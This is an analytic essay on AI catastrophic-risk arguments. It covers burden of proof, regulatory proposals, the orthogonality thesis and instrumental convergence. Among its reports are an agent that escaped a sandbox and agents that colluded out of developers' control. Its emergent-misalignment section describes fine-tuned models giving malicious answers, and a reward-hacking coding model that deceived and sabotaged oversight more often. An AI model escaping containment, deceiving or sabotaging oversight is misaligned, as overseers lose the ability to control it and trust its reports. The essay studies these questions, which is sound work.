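When neither side has good evidence for a premise, each tends to say that the other has the burden of proof. "Burden of proof" has at least three meanings, and someone who switches between them can seem to win an argument without giving any reasons.

In one sense, the burden of proof is the duty to give reasons for what one asserts. Both a person who says that AI will destroy humanity and a person who says that it won't have this duty. Someone who is merely unconvinced does not, because they have asserted nothing. A critic can therefore say "you have not convinced me" without defending it, but needs to give reasons if they go on to conclude "it is not going to happen".

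The phrase can also refer to a presumption, a rule about what to assume until somebody shows otherwise. Macagno (2010), in a study of Walton's theory of presumption, cites section 667 of the California Evidence Code, under which a court presumes that a person is dead if nobody has heard from them for five years. A relative who disagrees must then produce evidence, such as a recent letter. The presumption lets the court reach a conclusion from incomplete information by moving the burden to whoever disputes that conclusion.

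Finally, people use the phrase for a standard of proof, which is how probable a claim must be to justify action. American criminal courts convict only if guilt is proved beyond reasonable doubt, while most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely than not. *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010) distinguishes four such standards and uses them to define five types of legal burden.

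In a murder trial, the prosecution asserts guilt, the court presumes innocence and the standard of proof is high, so all three burdens fall on the same party. In other settings, they may not. A drug company may have to submit trial results before it can sell a pill, even if it has made no public claim about the pill's safety.

Philosophers distinguish cognitive from practical presumptions, and the difference matters for AI. If a colleague says she has a brother, we make a cognitive presumption that she does, because people are rarely wrong about that. A visitor to a building site should make a practical presumption that it is unsafe until someone has inspected it, even if most sites are safe on most days. This presumption guides behaviour under uncertainty, but it is not a reason to think that the site is in fact unsafe.

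Hahn and Oaksford (2007), in *The Burden of Proof and Its Role in Argumentation*, question how far the legal notion of burden of proof applies to ordinary argument. A court has to make a practical decision, but people in a discussion often want only to adjust their confidence in a claim, and it may not matter whether that confidence passes a fixed threshold. A reader whose estimate of catastrophic AI risk rises from 2% to 6% has learned something, even though nobody has met a burden of proof. *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) replies that the law's long practical experience still helps in modeling everyday argument, although the resulting model resembles the legal one in some important ways and differs in others.

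Much of this disagreement disappears once we know whether a discussion has to end in a decision. Someone who wants to know how likely a catastrophe is can weigh the evidence, as Hahn and Oaksford suggest. Legislators also need a threshold for acting and a rule for cases where evidence is missing, because doing nothing is itself a decision.

Theorists have also used the burden of proof to explain what is wrong with arguments from ignorance, such as "nobody has proved that ghosts don't exist, so they do". On this explanation, the speaker should prove the claim but instead expects the listener to disprove it. But failing to find something is sometimes good evidence that it isn't there. Searching a small flat for an hour without finding a cat gives you a stronger reason to think there is no cat than glancing through the letterbox does. "Nobody has shown that AI will kill us, so it won't" and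 "nobody has shown that AI is safe, so it will kill us" are both arguments from ignorance. The strength of each depends on how hard people have looked and how likely they were to find something if it was there.

### How probable is probable enough

Suppose a measure costs C and would prevent a loss L that will otherwise happen with probability p. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L, so the measure is worth paying for when p × L > C, or p > C/L. If C is 1 and L is 1,000, the threshold is 0.1%. At a probability of 0.05%, the expected loss is 0.5, which is less than the measure costs. At 2%, the expected loss is 20, and the measure is well worth paying for.

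Few measures would remove a danger completely. If a measure removes a fraction r of the probability, the threshold becomes C/(rL). A safety test that would stop one catastrophe in ten is therefore justified only if the probability of catastrophe is above 1%, compared with 0.1% for a perfect test. C must also include whatever people give up, which for a long halt to AI development includes any medicines that AI would have helped to find. If C is 300 for a halt, even a fully effective one is justified only if the probability is above 30%. So, using the same estimate of the danger, a person can consistently support mandatory testing and oppose a halt.

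The formula tells us how high p must be to matter, but we have to estimate p separately. Two people may agree that C is 1 and L is 1,000 while one puts p at 5% and the other at one in a million. Neither can correct the other by pointing to the size of L, because the badness of an event is not evidence that it will happen. Someone might argue that extinction would be so terrible that we must take it seriously, and conclude that there is a serious danger of it. This argument draws a claim about fact from a claim about action, and it will persuade only people who already accept the conclusion.

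Critics object that enormous values of L would justify almost anything. Someone who counts all the people who might ever live could set L at a quadrillion times C, and a probability of one in a quadrillion would then be enough. In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a vast reward. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

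One response is to ignore very small probabilities, though any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Another is to count the chance that a measure would cause extinction as well as the chance that it would prevent it. Suppose that halting AI has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a two-in-a-million chance of causing it, by depriving humanity of a defence against an engineered plague. The halt would then make extinction more likely, and a larger loss L would only strengthen the case against it. At probabilities this low, hardly anyone can tell whether a measure would help or harm.

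This objection is weaker against people who think the danger is substantial. Carlsmith's original estimate of around 5% would justify a fully effective measure once L exceeded 20 times C, and L can be that large without counting future generations. A critic of such a measure has to dispute either the 5% or the claim that the measure would work.

### Extraordinary claims

Marc Andreessen's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof is about both p and the standard of proof. As a claim about p, it is basically sound. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a claim after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Someone who starts at 0.1% therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 999 to reach 50%, compared with only 9 for someone who starts at 10%.

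But the maxim applies to AI only if catastrophe was improbable to begin with. That is the premise that Andreessen, who also accuses those who fear AI of contradicting themselves, left out, and it needs better support than the idea's sounding far-fetched. (The demand that believers in AGI first prove that a feasible method exists needs similar support.)

History offers some independent support. *Why They Disagree* also reconstructs the reasoning of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who argues that countermeasures have emerged with every technological breakthrough. A reader can check this against the record of, say, computer viruses without first deciding whether AI is dangerous. The record is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody could have lived to observe a history in which humanity died out. Disasters short of extinction are more informative. The record also comes from technologies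 that could not make plans, and people disagree about whether this difference from AI matters.

Someone on the other side could instead point out that no species has ever built something more capable than itself and kept control of it, which would make continued human control the extraordinary claim. That comparison isn't decisive either, since no species has tried. As Andreessen states it, the argument persuades only people who already agree. With the historical record added, it gives a neutral reader reason to accept the weaker conclusion that the case for catastrophe needs specific evidence about AI and cannot rest on a general fear of new technology.

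A reader can accept that catastrophe is an extraordinary claim without demanding extraordinary proof before acting. Suppose the reader initially puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.01%, and the threshold for acting is 0.1%. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10 would be enough to reach that threshold, and a good medical test can provide evidence that strong. The word "proof" is misleading here because it suggests that nobody should act until catastrophe is close to certain.

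Too strong a starting presumption can delay the acceptance of a correct theory, as happened in medicine. In the 1980s two Australian doctors, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, argued that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, which most specialists blamed on acid. Specialists dismissed the work, according to teaching material from FutureLearn, an online course provider. A double-blind trial of antibiotics in 1988 clearly demonstrated the bacterium's role, but the US National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. The material quotes a diagnosis of the mistake as "placing too heavy a burden on the bacterial theory". The case is memorable partly because the outsiders were right, and doctors have also rejected many theories that were wrong. Unlike the AI dispute, the ulcer dispute could also be settled by a trial, without waiting for a catastrophe.

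People who fear AI seem to accept that they have more to prove. *Why They Disagree* analysed podcast interviews and found that pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. It suggests that the pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length. The difference is small and reflects what speakers expected of one podcast's audience, which may have been wrong about who has the burden of proof. Speakers also left unstated about 9% of their factual premises, 40% of their definitions and 42% of their value judgements, so a judgement about what counts as extraordinary is the kind of premise that tends to go unstated.

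### "Prove that it is safe"

The opposite position is that developers must prove their systems safe. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) argues that the US government should determine whether the most advanced models are safe before companies release them, as it does with other products that can affect health and safety on a large scale. Such a law would create a practical presumption that a model is unsafe until someone has checked it, but would not imply that the model probably is unsafe.

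A demand for proof of safety still presupposes that the danger is credible. A publisher couldn't prove that a cookbook won't end civilisation, but nobody asks for proof because the danger isn't credible. People can imagine endless dangers, so anyone who demands proof of safety needs some independent evidence that the danger in question is likely enough to justify the cost of checking. If the check costs 1, the loss L is 1,000 and the check is fully effective, the evidence needs to support a probability of only 0.1%.

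Sexton concedes that catastrophic harm from AI is "still theoretical", but says that the capabilities behind it, especially in cybersecurity, are not. A reader who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can still examine those capabilities. They support vetting against misuse more directly than vetting against a loss of human control. Schiff (2026) supports the second kind of vetting in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, pointing to warnings from experts and executives and to cases in which developers lost control of colluding AI agents. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an agent escaped from a sandbox meant to isolate it.

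Executives may have commercial reasons for wanting regulation, so their warnings should carry somewhat less weight. The incidents are better evidence because they show that safeguards sometimes fail to contain AI agents, though not that people would be unable to reverse a failure. A neutral reader can reasonably conclude that the danger is credible enough to justify a check that imposes a fairly small burden, but would need further argument to support a ban.

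Demanding proof that AI is safe begs the question when someone does so only because they already think AI is dangerous, and then treats the lack of proof as evidence of danger. A related mistake concerns the standard of proof. *Why They Disagree* reconstructs the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's argument that controlling a superintelligence is effectively impossible in the long run. In this reconstruction, people would have to write the most complex software ever and keep it free of bugs for a hundred years or more to guarantee permanent safety. Someone who doubts the danger can readily admit that nobody has done anything like this. But that shows only that permanent safety cannot be guaranteed, and it cannot be guaranteed for dams either.

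Yampolskiy adds that an existential catastrophe allows no second chance, which makes small risks matter more, though how much more depends on their size. With a constant 0.1% chance of a fatal failure each year, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. With a 1% chance each year, it is about 63%. If engineers learn from smaller failures and the annual risk keeps falling, the total risk could stay low indefinitely. A neutral reader cannot infer from the lack of a guarantee which of these cases we are in, so the argument gives them reason to believe only the weaker conclusion that some risk will remain.

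### How real proposals allot the burden

The Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. This puts a heavy burden of proof on anyone who wants to build it. Experts disagree so widely about the risk that their disagreement alone would keep the prohibition in force. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders goes further and would ban superintelligence permanently, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Under that bill, developers would have no burden of proof they could meet. Restrictions this severe need a correspondingly high estimate of the danger to justify them.

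In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects a general pause. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. The first two points concern the downsides of pausing, and a reader can weigh them without settling how dangerous AI is. His belief that safe AI is possible is closer to the disputed question, and a reader who is undecided about the danger will want reasons for it. His plan would require developers to assess risks and accept outside testing and resident evaluators. They would also have to wait a fixed time before using a new model to help improve the next one, whether or not anyone had shown that the new model was dangerous. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, gives the proposed legal minimum as 60 to 90 days and Anthropic's current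 voluntary wait as 14 days.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose that developers show that "sufficient safeguards are in place" before passing each of a series of capability limits. This puts the burden of proof on developers, but it has little effect until someone decides what counts as sufficient. Constantin notes that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, calls it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, because Altman and Brockman do tie the first limit to whether people can still monitor what models do.

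Schiff's MONITOR Act and a bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress put the burden of proof on opposite parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes MONITOR as a full licensing regime in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says this would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

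Suppose, on the best evidence, a model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. A licensing body that wanted good evidence of safety would probably refuse approval, while a court would be unlikely to call a 2% risk imminent. If blocking the model would do 1 unit of harm and a catastrophe would do 1,000, the court's standard is far too high. A defender of the draft could reply that blocking a valuable model does much more harm than that, and that a demanding test protects companies from arbitrary officials. Both replies are about harms, and a reader can assess them without first agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is.

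| Proposal | Who must show what | If nobody shows anything | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Supporters of building it: scientific consensus on safety, and public support | Nobody may build it | Open letter without legal force |
| Sanders's bill | No showing would lift the ban | Nobody may build it | Unveiled 23 September; not law |
| Amodei's plan | Developers: risk assessments and test results | The wait still applies | Outline for legislation; Anthropic has adopted parts of it |
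| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Developers: sufficient safeguards | Capabilities stay below the next limit | Proposal to other companies; no limits set |
| MONITOR Act | Developers: whatever approval requires | No release | Introduced 3 December; not law |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The government: imminent catastrophic risk | Release goes ahead | Leaked discussion draft |

The rule for what happens when a required check isn't finished can matter more than the requirement itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework that would require a federal agency to evaluate each frontier model before release. The agency could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without a completed evaluation. The strength of the requirement would therefore depend on whether the agency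 had enough staff and tools to evaluate every new model on time.

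## The orthogonality thesis: can any intelligence have any goal?

Anyone who asks developers to show that a highly capable AI is safe assumes that its intelligence alone would not make it safe. The usual defence of that assumption is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. One of his examples is an AI whose only final goal is to count grains of sand.

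One of Bostrom's reasons is that we judge all possible minds by human ones. He borrows an illustration from Yudkowsky. Old science-fiction magazine covers showed alien monsters carrying off women in torn dresses, as if a creature that evolved entirely separately from us would find a human woman attractive. People who expect a superintelligence to be kind or modest because wise humans often are may be making the same mistake. This is a good reason to distrust that expectation, but it doesn't show what goals the machine would have instead.

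His other reason depends on what he means by intelligence:

1. Intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends.
2. An agent can use that skill in pursuit of almost any final goal.
3. So almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.

Line 1 is a stipulation, which is harmless as long as people who predict superintelligence mean the same thing by the word. Line 2 has independent support, at least for simple systems. A chess program that searches for winning moves will search just as well for losing ones if a programmer reverses its scoring, and someone who doubts that AI is dangerous can check this. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

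### Three readings of the thesis

People use the thesis to make three different claims:

- Possibility: almost any combination of intelligence and final goal could exist.
- Weak constraint: an agent's intelligence tells us little about its goals.
- Equal likelihood: an intelligent agent is about as likely to have any one goal as any other.

The name makes it easy to slide from one to another, because "orthogonal" describes perpendicular lines in geometry but often means "uncorrelated" in statistics.

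Imagine 1,000 advanced AI systems, of which ten have dangerous goals and the rest have harmless ones. Suppose the most intelligent systems are as likely as the others to be among the ten. The possibility reading is then true of dangerous goals, because some intelligent systems have them. The weak-constraint reading is also true, because intelligence makes no difference to whether a system's goals are dangerous. But only 1% of the systems are dangerous, so someone can consistently accept both readings and think catastrophe is unlikely.

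Bostrom's arguments do not support the equal-likelihood reading, which would make catastrophe much more likely because very few of the goals one could write down include any concern for people. He says in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and he thinks a superintelligence that only calculates digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. If so, the two are not equally likely. "All goals are equally likely" also has no definite meaning until someone decides how to count goals. "Make paperclips" could be one goal, or a thousand if each size of paperclip counts separately.

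A prediction of catastrophe needs a claim about the goals real systems will have. Bales and colleagues credit the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with pointing out that human intentions, technical limits and training materials will all restrict those goals. The thesis could therefore be true of possible agents in general but irrelevant to the ones people build. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reasonably concludes only that, since intelligence doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power, a system's intelligence gives developers no grounds for extreme confidence before deployment that it won't seek power.

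Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who has examined the classic arguments for AI risk, takes a similar view. He doesn't think the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence are wrong as their defenders usually state them, but he thinks that together they are far from enough to establish a high level of risk, although many presentations have treated them as sufficient. One of his correspondents replied that the early arguments were a vague first picture, which later work has filled in with details about how developers train AI. That may be a fair history of the field, but it means the case for a high level of risk now depends on those details.

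### Would a machine that understood morality act on it?

Even the possibility reading faces a serious philosophical challenge. Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks or wants. Some of them also believe that nobody can fully grasp a moral truth without being motivated to act on it, a view that philosophers call internalism. Together these ideas suggest an argument against the thesis:

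1. There are objective moral truths.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know them.
3. Any agent that knew them would act on them.
4. So any sufficiently intelligent agent would act morally.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the combination of the three premises the Moral Realism Tall Order and notes that philosophers dispute each of them. Someone who gave each premise a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give all three together a 12.5% chance.

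David Hume would have rejected line 3, because he thought beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If Bostrom's case rested on Hume, it would have little force against internalists, who think Hume was wrong. But Bostrom says the thesis can draw support from Hume's theory without presupposing it, and *Superintelligence 9*, a commentary on his later book, calls this wise because Hume's theory may be false. Bostrom suggests several ways the thesis could still hold if Hume was wrong. An agent might have other desires strong enough to override any moral motivation. It might be extremely intelligent and still never acquire the motivating beliefs, perhaps because it lacks some faculty for grasping moral facts. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires.

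With these suggestions, the argument no longer depends on Hume, but they don't refute the Tall Order. Anyone who accepts lines 2 and 3 already denies that a sufficiently intelligent agent could lack moral knowledge or override it, so asserting that it could would beg the question against them. The alien system is harder for them to dismiss, because an agent without beliefs has no moral beliefs that could motivate it. They would have to show that nothing without beliefs could be very good at prediction and planning.

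A neutral reader, who has not accepted line 3, can test it against other evidence. For example, people often do things they know are wrong. A moderate internalist explains this by saying that moral knowledge always provides some motivation but not always enough, and can therefore accept the possibility reading. That reading conflicts only with the stronger claim that moral knowledge always outweighs other motives in a sufficiently intelligent agent.

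The online essay *the domain of orthogonality* questions whether an AI could miss the moral facts. It argues that an AI whose plans affect people would have to predict how they will react. If moral truths shape human behaviour, the AI could not predict that behaviour well without learning those truths, and if moral truths motivate those who learn them, it would then act on them. The weak point is the step from predicting behaviour to grasping moral truths, since an anthropologist can predict how villagers will react to a broken taboo without believing that breaking it is wrong. The essay concedes that this kind of implicit knowledge might not motivate the AI, and that a sufficiently powerful AI might not need to predict people at all.

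The Tall Order would not guarantee our survival even if it were true, because objective morality might not favour us. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's later book in which the right thing to do is create as much pleasure as possible. A perfectly moral superintelligence might then replace human brains with matter that produces pleasure more efficiently. *Against Coercion* (2026) is more hopeful, and suggests that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, there is a decent chance that humans and AI will agree about them. But it also points out that an AI of this kind would follow objective values whether or not its designers wanted it to.

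### Building goodness into the word "intelligent"

People who have never heard of moral realism often make a shorter argument, that a machine intelligent enough to take over the world would be too intelligent to want to. Written out, it is:

1. A superintelligence would be truly intelligent.
2. Anything truly intelligent would have good goals.
3. So a superintelligence would have good goals.

Suppose someone defends line 2 by saying that a machine bent on making paperclips would not be *truly* intelligent, however well it planned. This makes good goals part of what "truly intelligent" means. Line 2 is then true by definition, but line 1 now includes the claim that the superintelligence will have good goals, which nobody undecided about the conclusion has a reason to accept. If "intelligent" means only "good at planning", line 1 is easy to accept, but line 2 needs evidence. *General purpose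 intelligence*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, aims to make people who believe line 2 argue for it instead of treating it as the default.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that it is highly unrealistic to separate intelligence from values, because perception, learning and reasoning evolved to serve the needs of living things, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to flourish. This argument doesn't beg the question, since readers can check it against biology. But AI systems develop through training rather than natural evolution, and an intelligence shaped by needs is not necessarily kind, since a wolf uses its intelligence to meet its own needs.

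*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), which tests AI models on ethical decisions drawn from science fiction, presents its results as a challenge to the thesis. It proposes that systems naturally acquire common sense as they approach general intelligence, which makes the paperclip story unlikely. Thorstad similarly cites evidence that language models consistently understand morality well and are therefore less prone to exploit a badly worded instruction. These findings weaken one old story, in which a superintelligence destroys the world because it takes a request too literally. They are less informative about a system that understands what people want but has a different goal.

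*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes a more general objection to the weak-constraint reading from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. He says that anyone who accepts the practical version of the thesis can't regard education, knowledge and enlightenment as means of moral improvement. The objection appeals to something a neutral reader may already believe about people. However, education may improve people because they start with sympathy for others and learn to apply it more widely. Whether an AI would start with anything similar depends on how developers train it.

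So the short argument persuades only people who already agree. The versions backed by evidence give a neutral reader reason to believe a weaker conclusion, that capable AI systems trained on human writing will usually understand what people value.

### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

The argument for catastrophe may depend on an ambiguity in the word "intelligent" too. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct it as follows:

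1. People may realistically build a superintelligent AI, and humans would not be able to control it. (They call this the singularity claim.)
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals. (The orthogonality thesis.)
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think both premises are true when read charitably, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In line 1, it means general intelligence, the broad kind humans have, which includes stepping back from a task to ask whether it is worth doing. In line 2, it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

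Müller and Cannon then try using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, line 2 becomes doubtful, because people reflect on their goals and revise them, and a superintelligence should be able to do the same. If both are about instrumental intelligence, line 1 becomes doubtful. An ordinary chess program works only with what is on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to work out that its electricity supply and its opponent's psychology also matter to winning. Müller and Cannon argue that a system able to widen its view this far starts to look like a general intelligence, and they see no reason why it should stop before questioning the goal of winning.

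Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with an imaginary superintelligent player of the board game Go. People who fear AI suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and even that it should kill everyone to improve its chances. Yet apparently it could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first two thoughts but rule out the third.

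The fault they describe is equivocation, not circularity. If they are right, a reader can accept both premises and still consistently reject the conclusion. For example, the reader could think that instrumental systems can have any goal but never escape control, while general systems escape control but also acquire good goals. A question-begging argument is valid, so anyone who accepts its premises must accept its conclusion. To fix the equivocation, the argument's defenders need a single meaning of "intelligence" that makes both premises plausible.

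Häggström replies that one meaning is enough, because all intelligence is instrumental. On his account, a superintelligence could think about ethics and about its own final goal, but it would judge any change by the goal it already had. A machine that wants to maximise paperclips would decide whether to switch to preserving ecosystems by working out which choice leads to more paperclips, and would usually keep its goal. He allows for exceptions, such as when a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the machine switches. The Go player could likewise understand that killing people causes suffering and not care, because suffering has no bearing on Go.

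That answers the charge of equivocation, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would have a stable goal. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that if it did, maximising paperclips was never really its goal. This makes final goals stable by definition. Häggström admits that the answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that stable final goals are possible, which the Tall Order would rule out. The definition also means that nobody can tell that a machine has a final goal just by watching it make paperclips for a year, because the goal might not survive further reflection.

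Häggström concludes that since the Tall Order might be false, the risk is greater than zero. This is true but weak, because almost any coherent story about the future has a probability above zero. He estimates the risk over the next hundred years at about 10%, but that estimate draws on reasons he gives in a separate book.

Bales and colleagues answer Müller and Cannon with historical examples rather than definitions. Some people have threatened large parts of humanity without the kind of self-examination that would have changed their goals. These people had general intelligence by anyone's standard, so general intelligence and terrible goals can coexist, at least at the human level. Müller and Cannon could reply that a far more intelligent being would reflect further, which is possible, but they would need to support that prediction separately.

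Müller and Cannon also invited criticism of their paper in an online discussion. One reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI believe only that a superintelligence *could* escape human control, not that it certainly would. Müller and Cannon agreed that this might change the structure of the argument. Others objected that the thesis doesn't limit which thoughts an agent can have, because an agent can consider any moral claim, or even believe it, without being motivated by it. This seems right, and it considerably weakens the Go example, which treats moral thoughts as unavailable to the machine. Another reader noted that reflection would make AI systems safe only if it led them all in a similar direction, and people who reflect on their values often reach very different conclusions.

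The same discussion includes a new version of the argument: if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligence that is out of control and can have any goal, there is an existential risk; there is such a prospect; so there is such a risk. This version is valid and does not equivocate. The disagreement is now about whether a system capable enough to escape control could also keep a goal that most people would find appalling, and a neutral reader can look for evidence about that.

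### Training capable models to behave badly

Since 2025, experiments have provided some evidence, though only from present-day systems. Betley and colleagues discovered an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that Betley's team further trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 coding requests with deliberately insecure answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

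Wang and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the experiment with bad advice. In each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with both correct and incorrect answers. They trained copies of GPT-4o on either the correct or the incorrect answers and tested them on 44 prompts. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or encouraged illegal or unethical acts, but not if it only expressed a wish for more power. Training on incorrect advice produced broad misalignment in all eight subjects, while training on correct advice did not. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. The researchers also rewarded a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, and misalignment appeared in many of those subjects too.

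Later work has found the effect in many other models. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, OLMo 3 7B, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice, and about 45% of its test answers were then misaligned. About 300 of the examples were enough to produce a similar rate, and every model they tried, from three families, became misaligned. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised the misalignment rate of the larger Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 26.8% after medical training, 34.5% after financial training and 27.3% after sports training, on 168 prompts outside those subjects. The studies used different prompts and graders, so their rates are not directly comparable.

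Researchers disagree about what causes emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues found patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to toxic or sarcastic characters, and could increase or reduce misalignment by strengthening or weakening them. They suggest that a model learns many characters from its initial training text, and that bad advice brings out the nasty ones. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model switches to an evil character. They used the original model's representations to measure how similar each test prompt was to the training data. The less similar the prompt, the less evil the answer, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the effect is broad but uneven across questions.

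On either account, these experiments support the possibility reading for systems of roughly present-day ability. The same model can give helpful or malicious answers depending on a small amount of extra training, so its ability does not settle which kind it will give. However, the experiments did not show that the models had acquired a final goal that they pursue from one situation to the next, which is different from a habit of giving malicious answers.

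The results also bear on internalism, the claim that moral knowledge motivates good conduct. Wang and colleagues needed only about 120 examples of secure code to almost eliminate the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. This quick recovery suggests that the model had not lost its understanding of how to behave well. An internalist may answer that the model never truly grasped any moral truth. But if the internalist accepts only good conduct as evidence of a true grasp, the claim that everyone with such a grasp behaves well becomes true by definition.

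The experiments give the weak-constraint reading some support, because models of several sizes and families became misaligned. But they cannot show how intelligence and goals are related in systems far more capable than these. They also count against the claim that all goals are equally likely, because the outcomes were not random. The models' behaviour tended to match the examples they were given, good or bad, and the misaligned models acted like recognisably human villains rather than pursuing arbitrary goals such as counting sand.

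These experiments also don't measure how often developers will produce such behaviour by accident, since the researchers chose the bad data on purpose. Wang and colleagues describe some ways this could happen in practice. When they mixed good and bad health advice, mild misalignment appeared with only 25% bad answers, so careless data collection could be enough. As models become more capable than their supervisors, training might also reward wrong answers that nobody notices. In an early test of that possibility, a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks deceived more and sabotaged oversight more often, though it did not become broadly malicious.

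### A verdict for each reading

The argument for the possibility reading gives a neutral reader reason to believe its conclusion. It doesn't rely on Hume, and goal-neutral planning programs, intelligent people with terrible aims and the training experiments all support it. It won't persuade someone who already accepts the whole Tall Order, but that combination of claims needs at least as much defence as the thesis does.

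The arguments for the weak-constraint reading support only a weaker conclusion, that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals. Intelligence might still make good goals somewhat more likely, or reflection might lead very capable systems towards a few stable goals, a possibility Häggström takes seriously. It therefore remains an open question how much a system's intelligence should reassure us.

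The argument that all goals are equally likely persuades only people who already agree, because it treats an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. Readers would have no reason to accept this unless they already thought training has almost no influence on what an AI ends up wanting.

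## Instrumental convergence: would most agents seek power?

We may be able to predict some of the steps an AI will take toward its final goal even if we can't predict the goal itself. A machine that calculates digits of pi and a machine that counts grains of sand would both need electricity, and neither could continue if switched off. Bostrom generalised this observation into the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that some means "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different goals and in many situations, and inferred that they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His examples include staying in existence and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Later writers have grouped most of his examples under the term "power".

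### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad points out that Bostrom's statement runs together two claims, and that the case for catastrophe needs a third. With simpler labels than his, they are:

- Usefulness: power would help agents achieve a wide range of final goals.
- Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to seek power.
- Catastrophic pursuit: they would be likely to seek so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

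Usefulness is the easiest to defend, because a reader with no opinion about AI can see that money and information help with most projects. There are exceptions, such as the goal of doing nothing. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom also needs to explain what it means to "promote" a goal. For example, money might promote a goal whenever it makes success more probable, or only when it suits the goal in some further way. That is a real gap, but clear cases such as the need for electricity don't depend on how philosophers fill it.

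Thorstad uses himself as an example to show that pursuit is a stronger claim than usefulness. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent may not pursue the most effective means to one goal, because its other goals may count against using them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* similarly objects that stories about convergence involve an agent with one overriding goal, while evolved agents have many values. But having many goals is reassuring only if some of them weigh against harming people, and an AI that only wanted to make paperclips, staples and drawing pins would have no such goal.

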